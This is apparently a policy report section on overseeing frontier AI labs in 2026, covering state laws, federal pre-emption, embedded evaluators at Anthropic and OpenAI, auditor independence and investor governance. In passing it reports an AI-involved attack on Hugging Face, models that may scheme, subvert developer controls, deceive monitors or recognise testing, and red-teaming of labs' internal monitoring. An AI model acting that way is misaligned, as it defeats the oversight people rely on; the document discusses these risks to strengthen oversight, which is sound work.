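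But the charge fits some parts of the outline better than others. A waiting period for much stronger models would hold back the leading lab, which in November 2026 was arguably Anthropic. Outside testing could well protect incumbents if it applied to every startup, but much less so if it applied only to companies above a revenue threshold like the one in SB 53. Legislators can respond to the warning by keeping the companies from choosing the evaluators or drafting the standards. Amodei's motives do not settle whether the plan would make AI safer.

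#### OpenAI's requests

OpenAI also asked in 2026 for a stronger SB 53. On the day the Midas Project's allegation appeared in Fortune, Sam Altman called for federal regulation and for government help with an international treaty to slow AI development. Lawmakers could strengthen SB 53 by requiring safety cases during frontier training, as OpenAI proposed in September. SB 53 requires a public report only when a developer releases a model, so this would bring the check forward to training, when the 2026 incidents happened.

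The weakness is that the lab would write the case for its own safety. Unless someone else had to accept that case, the requirement might do little more than produce longer documents. Critics can also object that OpenAI is asking for new rules while a complaint about the existing ones is unresolved. The unresolved complaint is a good reason to enforce SB 53, but not to reject an improvement to it.

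#### Licensing

Under a licensing law, a developer would need permission before training or releasing a model above some threshold, much as a drug company needs approval before selling a medicine. Altman suggested a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023. The main advantage of licensing is that the company would have to show that its model was safe enough, rather than the state having to show that the company had done something wrong.

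Drug regulators can rely on clinical trial methods refined over decades, but nobody has an equivalent for frontier models. A licensing agency without good tests would either approve nearly everything, lending its authority to models it did not understand, or refuse so much that companies moved elsewhere. Licenses also favor established firms, which can afford the lawyers, and they don't stop a developer abroad from releasing its model weights for anyone to download.

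The disclosure statements required in New York and Illinois could be a first step toward licensing, since a large developer already can't legally operate there without a current filing. A legislature could add conditions one at a time, starting with ones officials can check, such as a completed audit or working monitors on every test of a hacking agent. This would be slower than passing a full licensing law, but legislators would add each condition only after the previous one had been shown to be workable.

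### The federal position

The United States has no federal counterpart to these laws. When the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, he said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reported. In November 2026, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Earlier that month, he had said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China.

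Federal attempts to override state AI laws, known as pre-emption, have so far not displaced the three frontier laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for legislation to replace them. Overriding a state statute takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, so the order did not itself repeal any of these laws. SB 53 remains in force, and in November 2026 New York was already registering developers for the RAISE Act, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

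Those who favor pre-emption argue that companies cannot follow fifty different sets of rules. This is a serious concern for AI regulation in general, but a weaker one for frontier safety, because the three states have almost the same definitions and one framework could satisfy most of the requirements in all of them. The differences between the states will probably grow once Illinois starts its audits and New York writes regulations.

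The states have also prepared for a federal law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In California and New York, officials can let developers follow a federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's, if it is at least equivalent. Illinois offers a wider exemption, but only if the federal rule also requires independent audits. Congress could therefore replace much of the state reporting system by passing an equally strict law.

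According to Mills, a bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced on September 24, 2026 would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A violation that lasted 90 days could bring a $22.5 million fine, far more than any of the three states can demand for a single violation. Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about three hours, so the board's other powers would matter more than its fines. A federal law that banned state rules without replacing them would leave officials with, at most, the deception and nuisance claims they were using in 2026.

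## Giving outside evaluators access and independence

Officials who enforce the frontier AI laws mostly read what the labs send them. Outside evaluators can examine models and records themselves, but only as far as a lab allows. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab over a period of time. By mid-November both companies had made arrangements with some evaluators.

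### Testing, auditing and supervising

A tester measures what a model can do and how it behaves. An auditor checks whether a company's procedures work, for instance whether its monitors cover every place where it runs a model. A supervisor follows the company's decisions as it makes them and can order it to change them, as bank supervisors do.

Outside evaluators have so far mostly tested models. OpenAI has let them test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and their tests of GPT-5 covered deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks, among other things.

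The Hugging Face attack shows how the three jobs differ. Someone who tested the finished model would have learned that it was good at hacking. An auditor might have discovered in June that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its models' written reasoning during the tests involved. Only a supervisor could have forbidden the company to restart its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, argues that tests of a final model could not have caught the attack. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), it points out that a model can do harm inside a company long before release, that much of the risk depends on the company's controls, and that models may recognize when someone is testing them. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, but the timing of the attack supports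 its argument.

METR had already moved partway from testing to auditing. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it tested four companies' most capable internal models and also collected non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. The companies decided which of that information METR could disclose.

### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

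OpenAI announced four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that analyzes the inner workings of models. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of its pilot, which lasts six weeks from early December.

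| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves the individual Transluce staff |
| Who pays | Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI supplies its computing power, devices and workspace |
| What they may see | Employee-like access | Models, records and staff within a scope agreed for each assessor |
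| Who may redact or delay | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| What happens in a dispute | METR can publish its disagreement | Transluce can appeal to executives and to the OpenAI Foundation's SSC |

### Who selects the evaluator and who pays

Anthropic wants its evaluators to be experts and to hold no equity in the company, but Anthropic itself decides who qualifies. Social ties can matter as well as financial ones. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not, partly because of METR's own disclosures. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it shares a research center with some lab staff. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. METR deserves some credit for volunteering this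 information, and in such a small field, people with no ties to the labs may not know where to look for problems.

Goodfire is harder to call independent. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for over $5 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*), and Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it looks more like contracting than auditing.

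Anthropic has chosen to pay one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic wrote that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic conceded in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

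Nonprofits can avoid some of this dependence. METR secured commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, which should make it easier for METR to refuse bad terms. But a lab can withhold access as well as money. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore be writing its report on the pilot while negotiating for the fuller assessment.

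#### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment on who should choose and pay pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Nobody has run such an experiment on AI auditors. Gujarat already required many industrial plants to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' pollution and reported it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

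The experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers and the regulator changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

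Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once and were more truthful under the new ones, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

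The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters. Because the researchers introduced several changes together, the experiment can't show exactly how much each one contributed.

Labs now choose their evaluators much as the plants did, so the warning applies to them too. A central fund would be easy to copy. Repeat measurements would also work for some AI audits, since a second team could analyze a sample of the same test transcripts and compare its conclusions with the first team's.

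The rest of the Gujarat scheme is harder to apply to AI. Engineers there could measure the same chimney again and compare the result with a legal limit. There is no agreed measure of whether a model would undermine its developer, so nobody can pay evaluators according to how accurately they report it. A partial substitute would be to plant known flaws in a test system and count how many the evaluators find.

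Random assignment also needs a large pool of interchangeable auditors. Few groups are qualified, and METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. A lottery might also send specialists in model internals to judge biological risks. A public body could instead choose among the qualified groups, which would at least take the choice away from the lab. This arrangement would also need some enforcement behind it, as in Gujarat, where the regulator could punish the worst-polluting plants.

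### What the evaluator may see

Anthropic says employee-like access lets evaluators watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about it and talk to staff. METR's team uses Anthropic's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Transluce says its own access is not comparable. It will see a few of OpenAI's models, including at least one that the company uses only internally, along with their raw written reasoning, selected alignment tests and records of earlier runs. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

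Apollo's questions are more ambitious. It will look for evidence that training rewarded models for subverting their developers' controls, or that models tried to do so in tests or in daily use at OpenAI. It will also assess whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. For the first stage, OpenAI has agreed to provide training checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training), training data and monitoring records.

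Sam Altman promised employee-level access on September 12. Many safety researchers think OpenAI's new safety program falls far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees, though he thinks the program plausibly satisfies the weaker commitment the companies signed at the White House. OpenAI calls the program a first phase, so Altman's promise is best judged as not kept so far.

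Labs have a legitimate security reason to limit access. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models and later probed METR's systems, although METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An evaluator that held copies of unreleased models would be an obvious target. But at both companies embedded staff work on the lab's own premises and devices, which avoids much of that risk, so security is a weaker reason to restrict what they may look at there.

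### Who may redact or delay a report

On November 5, METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where the redactions mattered.

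*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had probably sped up about twofold. In August, Anthropic had published a report saying that AI had sped up its research by less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. An outsider with only the public version could not have found this discrepancy.

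Readers still have to take METR's word for how it weighed the evidence. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks evaluators should avoid asking for that kind of trust. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that labs' safety claims are too vague to verify, and that investigators should produce and publish new evidence instead. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators as well as the labs, and a lab would find it harder to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator.

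Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, though, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up AI research could help every competitor go faster. As a compromise, Anthropic could show the full evidence to a second evaluator or a government body, which could then publish whether it agreed with METR.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a manager ignored an alert, Apollo would need either OpenAI's confirmation or a record of the alert and the response before it could publish the claim. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions.

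OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators make them public, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is normal in computer security, where publishing a flaw early helps attackers. It makes less sense for a finding about management, since nobody can exploit the news that a manager ignored an alert.

More worryingly, Transluce agreed not to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found one of them deceiving its monitors, the SSC would receive the full findings, but the public would not. An unreleased prototype took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so this restriction covers the kind of model that has already caused trouble.

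### What happens when evaluator and lab disagree

Transluce can take a dispute about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the SSC, or directly to the SSC. The SSC can halt a release, but it has no known staff to investigate a dispute.

METR has shown at Anthropic that an evaluator can publicly disagree with a lab and be invited back. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that appeared after the model's release.

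In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

An evaluator that accepts a lab's conclusion but criticizes its reasoning is probably doing more than approving whatever it receives. But both times, METR agreed with Anthropic on the most important question. Nobody knows how either company would respond if an embedded evaluator concluded that a finished model was too dangerous to release.

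### Proposals for stronger audits

Illinois is the first state to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Amodei's proposed legislation would also require labs to admit evaluators. A legal duty is a real improvement on a voluntary arrangement, which a lab can end when it becomes inconvenient. Mandatory audits could still recreate the old system in Gujarat if the companies choose and pay their auditors, and the auditors may have little to criticize if they check only whether a company followed a framework it wrote itself.

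An "independent audit" can involve very different amounts of scrutiny. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who founded the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, and his colleagues propose four levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Each level requires more access and provides more assurance than the one below it. Level 1 is a time-limited audit with restricted access, similar to the outside testing that labs already allow. At Level 4, auditors would verify a company's claims continuously and thoroughly enough to catch deliberate deception, so that rival governments could rely on the results in a treaty.

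A legislature or a large customer could use the scale to demand a particular level. Transluce's six-week pilot would probably fall near the bottom. METR's standing team at Anthropic ranks higher, but six people using a company's own systems would struggle to catch it if it were determined to deceive them.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want to go beyond auditing. They propose a supervisor inside each lab, with an employee's access, money from a pool to which all the labs contribute, and authority to stop three kinds of action:

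- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment

A concern would go first to a named senior person at the lab, then to the board and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The person with the power to stop the lab would not report to its chief executive. The researchers think a contract could set this up now, but that making it last would require a law.

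The proposal would fill the largest gap in the autumn arrangements, since neither company has given an outsider the power to stop anything. But a mistaken stop could be very expensive, so the contract would need to specify what evidence justifies one and how the lab could appeal. The lab could also define the forbidden actions so narrowly that the supervisor never had grounds to act. Even with grounds, a supervisor might hold back. The researchers cite the Swiss financial regulator FINMA, which had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

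### How audits fail and how to notice

Readers of an evaluation can spot a narrow scope by comparing what the evaluators examined with where the lab has had trouble. In the first phase of its alignment assessment at OpenAI, METR will study misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but it might miss similar problems in smaller runs. Transluce has promised to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should make omissions easier to find.

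The public can see that access came late only if evaluators publish dates. In 2025 METR said it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. OpenAI denied compromising on safety. Even with good access, a review can arrive late. METR published its judgment of Anthropic's July 15 models 113 days later, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in the meantime. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that labs publish how long each model took to build and how long outsiders took to check it, so that everyone can see whether checking is falling behind.

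An evaluator's dependence on its client rarely shows in a single report. In Gujarat, it showed in how many readings fell just below the limit. With AI labs, warning signs would include an evaluator that never finds a serious fault, or results that repeatedly fall just below a threshold. METR's record is fairly reassuring. In 2026, its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and, with a colleague from Redwood Research, another three weeks attacking OpenAI's. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

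Finding vulnerabilities achieves little if nobody has to fix them. For each finding, readers should look for how and when the lab responded and what it changed. After METR criticized Anthropic's February Risk Report, Anthropic planned revisions, which METR also reviewed. METR published its original review as well, and recommended that people read that one to see what Anthropic had written before anyone checked it.

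## What investors can demand

American law requires a company selling shares in a public offering to publish a prospectus, and investors can sue if it is materially misleading. Evaluators, by contrast, see only what a lab agrees to show them. Anyone can read Anthropic's prospectus, which the company filed publicly on October 26, 2026, before its shares began trading on November 19.

### What to read in a prospectus

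Five questions cover most of what matters for oversight:

1. Who holds the votes? Compare each group's share of the votes with its share of the company. The details are usually in a section called "Description of Capital Stock".
2. Who appoints the directors? Count the seats that each group fills, and look for empty ones.
3. Who can remove the safeguards for the company's mission, and with what majority? The answer may be in an exhibit, meaning a contract or charter attached to the filing.
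4. What limits are there on lawsuits? Some companies make stockholders sue in one particular court, go to private arbitration or own a minimum amount of stock first.
5. What else do the directors and largest holders own? American rules require a company to describe dealings worth more than $120,000 in which a director, a senior executive or a holder of over 5% of the shares has a material interest.

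The risk factors are worth reading too, although lawyers fill much of that section with standard warnings. Anthropic's run to more than 90 pages, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, and include existential risks to humanity and the difficulty of replacing the company's directors. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the full filing for *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down how much the company would sacrifice for safety. His more useful finding for an investor who cares about risk is that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

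### Who controls Anthropic

Many companies have dual-class shares, meaning that the shares they sell to the public carry fewer votes than the founders' shares. Anthropic has created five classes. The table combines descriptions from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

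| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other stockholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote together | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, plus Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, in a single share | No |
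| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors, with a single share | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders' share of the votes also decides who fills the three board seats that the trust doesn't. Anthropic tells buyers of Class A shares that they generally can't affect the outcome of any vote "regardless of how they vote". Before the offering, investors who held preferred stock elected one director, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer loops. Outside investors therefore had more say over the board when the company was private.

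The founders' voting majority doesn't depend on how much of the company they own. New shares can't dilute it, and Lichtenberg calculates that each founder could give away 98% of their stock and keep a say in it. The public's votes would count only if most of the founders couldn't agree on how to cast their own votes, which would then generally follow the split among Class A votes (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

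The special share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at the company. The board would then split into three groups with three-year terms, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Investors could vote on only about a third of the seats each year, and the trust would still fill most of them.

#### How independent the trust is

The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, so their influence depends on whom they appoint and on filling the seats promptly. In early October 2026, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant, which left the trust without a majority. The board had three directors whom the trust had chosen and three whom it hadn't, and the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie.

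The trustees include former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, a national security expert, a physicist and a global health executive. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The founders helped select the first trustees. In *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier says this could either protect the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

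Because the trust elects most of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the requirement to have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. The board's safety and risk committee consists of two directors appointed by the trust, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell.

### Could outside investors end the trust?

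Under a failsafe, a large majority of stockholders can change or end the trust without the trustees' consent. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance explains that the required majority grows over time because commitment matters more as the technology becomes more powerful. Reports put the figure at 85%. The rule isn't in the company's pre-offering charter, which loops checked, so it is presumably in the agreement that governs the trust. The trust's rules were still secret days before the public filing, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026).

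An investor therefore has to test more than one reading of the 85%. The first is 85% of the general vote. Outside investors hold less than 49.9%, so even together they would fall more than 35 points short. Even with the founders' support, reaching 85% would take about 70% of the Class A votes (34.9 out of 49.9).

If the rule ignores the founders' special share and counts ordinary shares of every class, the seven founders together hold about 10%. Each owns about 240 million shares, which makes 1.68 billion out of a total of roughly 16.9 billion. That total follows from the 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, that Anthropic put into its Public Benefit Fund. Everyone besides the founders and the fund holds the other 85%, and the new shares sold in November add about one percentage point to that.

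On this second reading, outside investors could just about reach the threshold if Amazon, Google, every employee and every pension fund voted the same way. That won't happen, because many small shareholders never vote and Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

Mowshowitz reads the filing as giving the founders a more practical way to overrule the trust, since they can do so if the employees agree. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported in September that the employees' shares would break ties on some corporate issues. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders, two of whom run the company, are the people best placed to overrule the trustees. For outside investors, the failsafe that Anthropic described in 2023 hardly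 exists any more.

### Investors with contracts

Some investors have influence that doesn't come from votes. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, Google bought about $10 billion of stock alongside the offering, which reduced the further financing Anthropic could request from Google from $20 billion to $10 billion. Broadcom bought about $1 billion, and it also supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers to lend it money for the rent.

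The exhibits show what these partners can ask for. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and that Amazon has capped its stake at 12%. Revenue targets could be a problem for safety. If Anthropic held back a model for three months and missed a target, it could lose money it needed for computing power without anyone voting against the pause. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, recommends that investors test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. They could ask Anthropic for a yes-or-no answer on whether its financing agreements excuse a target missed because of a safety delay.

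The company expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and the private sale, so a lender or supplier would struggle to impose terms on it in 2027. That could change quickly because the company has some $895 billion in future spending commitments.

### OpenAI's offering

In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially to go public, and at the end of November the offering was still only planned. Under American rules, it must publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors. Fifteen days is a short time to read several hundred pages, so it makes sense for investors to prepare their questions in advance.

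One demand investors can make concerns Sam Altman's other investments. Altman was a large shareholder in Reddit when OpenAI agreed in May 2024 to pay for its content, and he had invested $375 million in Helion, a nuclear fusion company that was then reportedly discussing selling electricity to OpenAI. In 2023 he told the US Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI. Someone who owns part of a supplier but has no equity in OpenAI gains when the supplier charges OpenAI more, and loses nothing himself.

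OpenAI said that its independent directors approved the Reddit agreement, which is the usual remedy for such a conflict. This works if the directors know what the executive owns and what else OpenAI could have bought. The prospectus should list Altman's current stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI, the size of each contract and who approved it. Any OpenAI stock he has since received would align his interests more closely with those of its other investors, but would also give him a personal reason to favor profit over the mission. Other directors' business ties need the same scrutiny.

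The second thing to look for is any change in the OpenAI Foundation's power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Harvard law professor Jesse Fried told Gioino (2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*) that he wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if its structure kept it from getting a reasonable price. Even without a formal demand from investors, OpenAI would have an argument for weakening the Foundation's powers if enough large funds offered a lower price because of them.

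### How shareholders have voted on AI

Google's parent, Alphabet, has been listed for years, so it offers better evidence of how shareholders vote. Glass Lewis, which advises large investors on how to vote, found in *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) that average support for proposals about AI at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta was 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026.

These figures understate support among outside investors, because founders control 60.8% of the votes at Meta and 52.9% at Alphabet. If the founders voted against a proposal, support among everyone else is the reported support divided by the remaining votes. At Meta, 26.5% of all votes supported giving each share one vote. Everyone other than the founders held 39.2% of the votes, so their estimated support was 68% (26.5 divided by 39.2).

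| Proposal in 2026 | Company | Reported support | Estimated support without the founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | Meta | 26.5% | 68% |
| One vote per share | Alphabet | 31.2% | 66% |
| Report on risks from the data used for AI | Meta | 10.2% | 26% |
| Report on risks from the data used for AI | Alphabet | 12.3% | 26% |
| Report on AI, data centers and emissions targets | Amazon | 18.4% | No founder majority |
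| Report on AI, data centers and emissions targets | Meta | 6.9% | 18% |
| Report on AI, data centers and emissions targets | Alphabet | 7.4% | 16% |
| Make the audit committee responsible for AI oversight | Alphabet | 3.7% | 8% |

The estimates are probably a little low. Some outside shareholders don't vote, which makes the founders' share of the votes cast larger than the share used in the calculation.

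Amazon's shareholders seemed to care more than twice as much about emissions as those of Meta and Alphabet, but most of that difference disappears when the founders' votes are excluded. Excluding them also makes it clear that outside shareholders want equal voting rights. They lost because the shares they were voting to abolish carry extra votes.

Dual-class shares can't explain why the proposal on AI oversight failed. Even if the founders cast all their votes against it, about 92% of the other votes didn't support it.

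One explanation is that investors don't care much about AI risk. Another is that this proposal was weak, because an audit committee checks a company's accounts and its members may know nothing about dangerous models. Glass Lewis suggests that shareholders worried about overloading these committees, and that shareholders rarely override a board unless someone identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution. A proposal for an AI advisory council of workers at Amazon got 0.001% of the vote.

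The number of AI proposals reached double digits for the first time in 2026, and the new ones differed from the old, so the fall in average support doesn't show that investors lost interest. Support barely moved where shareholders voted on the same proposal twice. The data proposal went from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta and from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet, while Amazon's emissions proposal fell from 20.1% to 18.4%. A report on training data has steadily won a quarter of outside votes, which is modest but real support. No proposal in the table covered loss of control or the power to halt a model, so nobody knows how investors would vote on a well-drafted one.

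Companies can keep some shareholder proposals off the ballot. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, used to review their reasons, but it stopped for the 2026 season. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals, and the SEC's staff agreed on only five. The next season, without these reviews, Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none of them went to a vote.

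At Anthropic, any shareholder proposal that the founders opposed would lose. A high vote for it among Class A holders could still embarrass the board if that vote were disclosed. A proposal at Meta to disclose voting results by share class won near-majority support among outside shareholders. Anthropic's investors could ask for the same disclosure at their first annual meeting, and providing it would cost the company almost nothing.

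Large investors have opposed dual-class shares for years, but with little success before they buy, when it matters most. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, cited by Lichtenberg. Ritter also found that in the three years after listing, technology companies with dual-class shares returned about 19 percentage points more than comparable stocks, and those with a single class returned 2.4 points less. These returns help explain why funds keep buying, but they don't prove that founder control causes good returns, because founders of the most promising companies can probably insist on keeping control.

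### Suing over a company's public purpose

Stockholders who think a public benefit corporation's directors have neglected its mission can sue in Delaware only if they together own at least 2% of the shares. Once the company is listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less.

For a company worth $1 trillion, listing reduces the threshold from $20 billion to $2 million. At Anthropic's closing price of $88.91 on November 20, $2 million buys about 22,500 shares. A small charity could afford that, as could a few hundred employees acting together. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, so its threshold remains about $17 billion until it lists. Nearly no one except the Foundation, Microsoft and a few very large funds can meet that.

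Even if stockholders can sue at little cost, the right to do so may be worth little. No stockholder is known to have won a suit of this kind. Because of the business judgment rule, stockholders who sued over a risky release would probably lose if the minutes showed that the directors had read the test results, discussed the danger to the public and heard a reason to go ahead. They would have a better chance if the board had never seen the results.

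Investors have also had few PBCs to sue. Publicly traded PBCs include the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). None of them sells a product that could cause a catastrophe, so a lack of successful cases is weak evidence of how a court would treat a frontier lab that had ignored its own safety tests.

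Before suing, a stockholder can use two rights that cost less than a lawsuit. Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. A stockholder can ask which measures the company will use and object early if they are vague. A stockholder with a proper purpose can also demand certain records, including board minutes. A request for the board minutes about one specific release decision is more likely to succeed than a request for everything about safety.

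Ordinary securities law may be the stronger tool. If a company falsely tells investors that it monitors all its internal tests, those who lose money can sue over the statement without proving anything about the company's mission. But they can sue only over financial losses, so a dangerous practice that never moved the share price would give them no claim.

### Should investors be able to remove the guardians?

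Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter think the danger lies in guardians whom investors can't remove. According to a summary of their paper, Ben & Jerry's independent directors could damage its parent, Unilever, as much as they liked, and the dispute over Israel very quickly cut Unilever's value by almost $10 billion. New York State's pension fund sold $111 million of Unilever shares.

Supporters of such structures sometimes cite Hershey and Novo Nordisk, two successful companies controlled by mission-driven bodies. Fried and Reiter reply that those bodies exist to make money for their beneficiaries, so they want roughly what investors want. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, may have to stop a profitable product.

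This is why Fried prefers Anthropic's arrangement. He told Gioino that guardians who know investors can dismiss them will push the company in a certain direction but "can't go too far". He also admits that nobody has tested the arrangement. But he made this argument in June, months before Anthropic revealed the founders' 50.1%. If outside investors can't realistically end the trust, they can't provide the discipline he describes. The founders can, but their aims may be quite different from a pension fund's.

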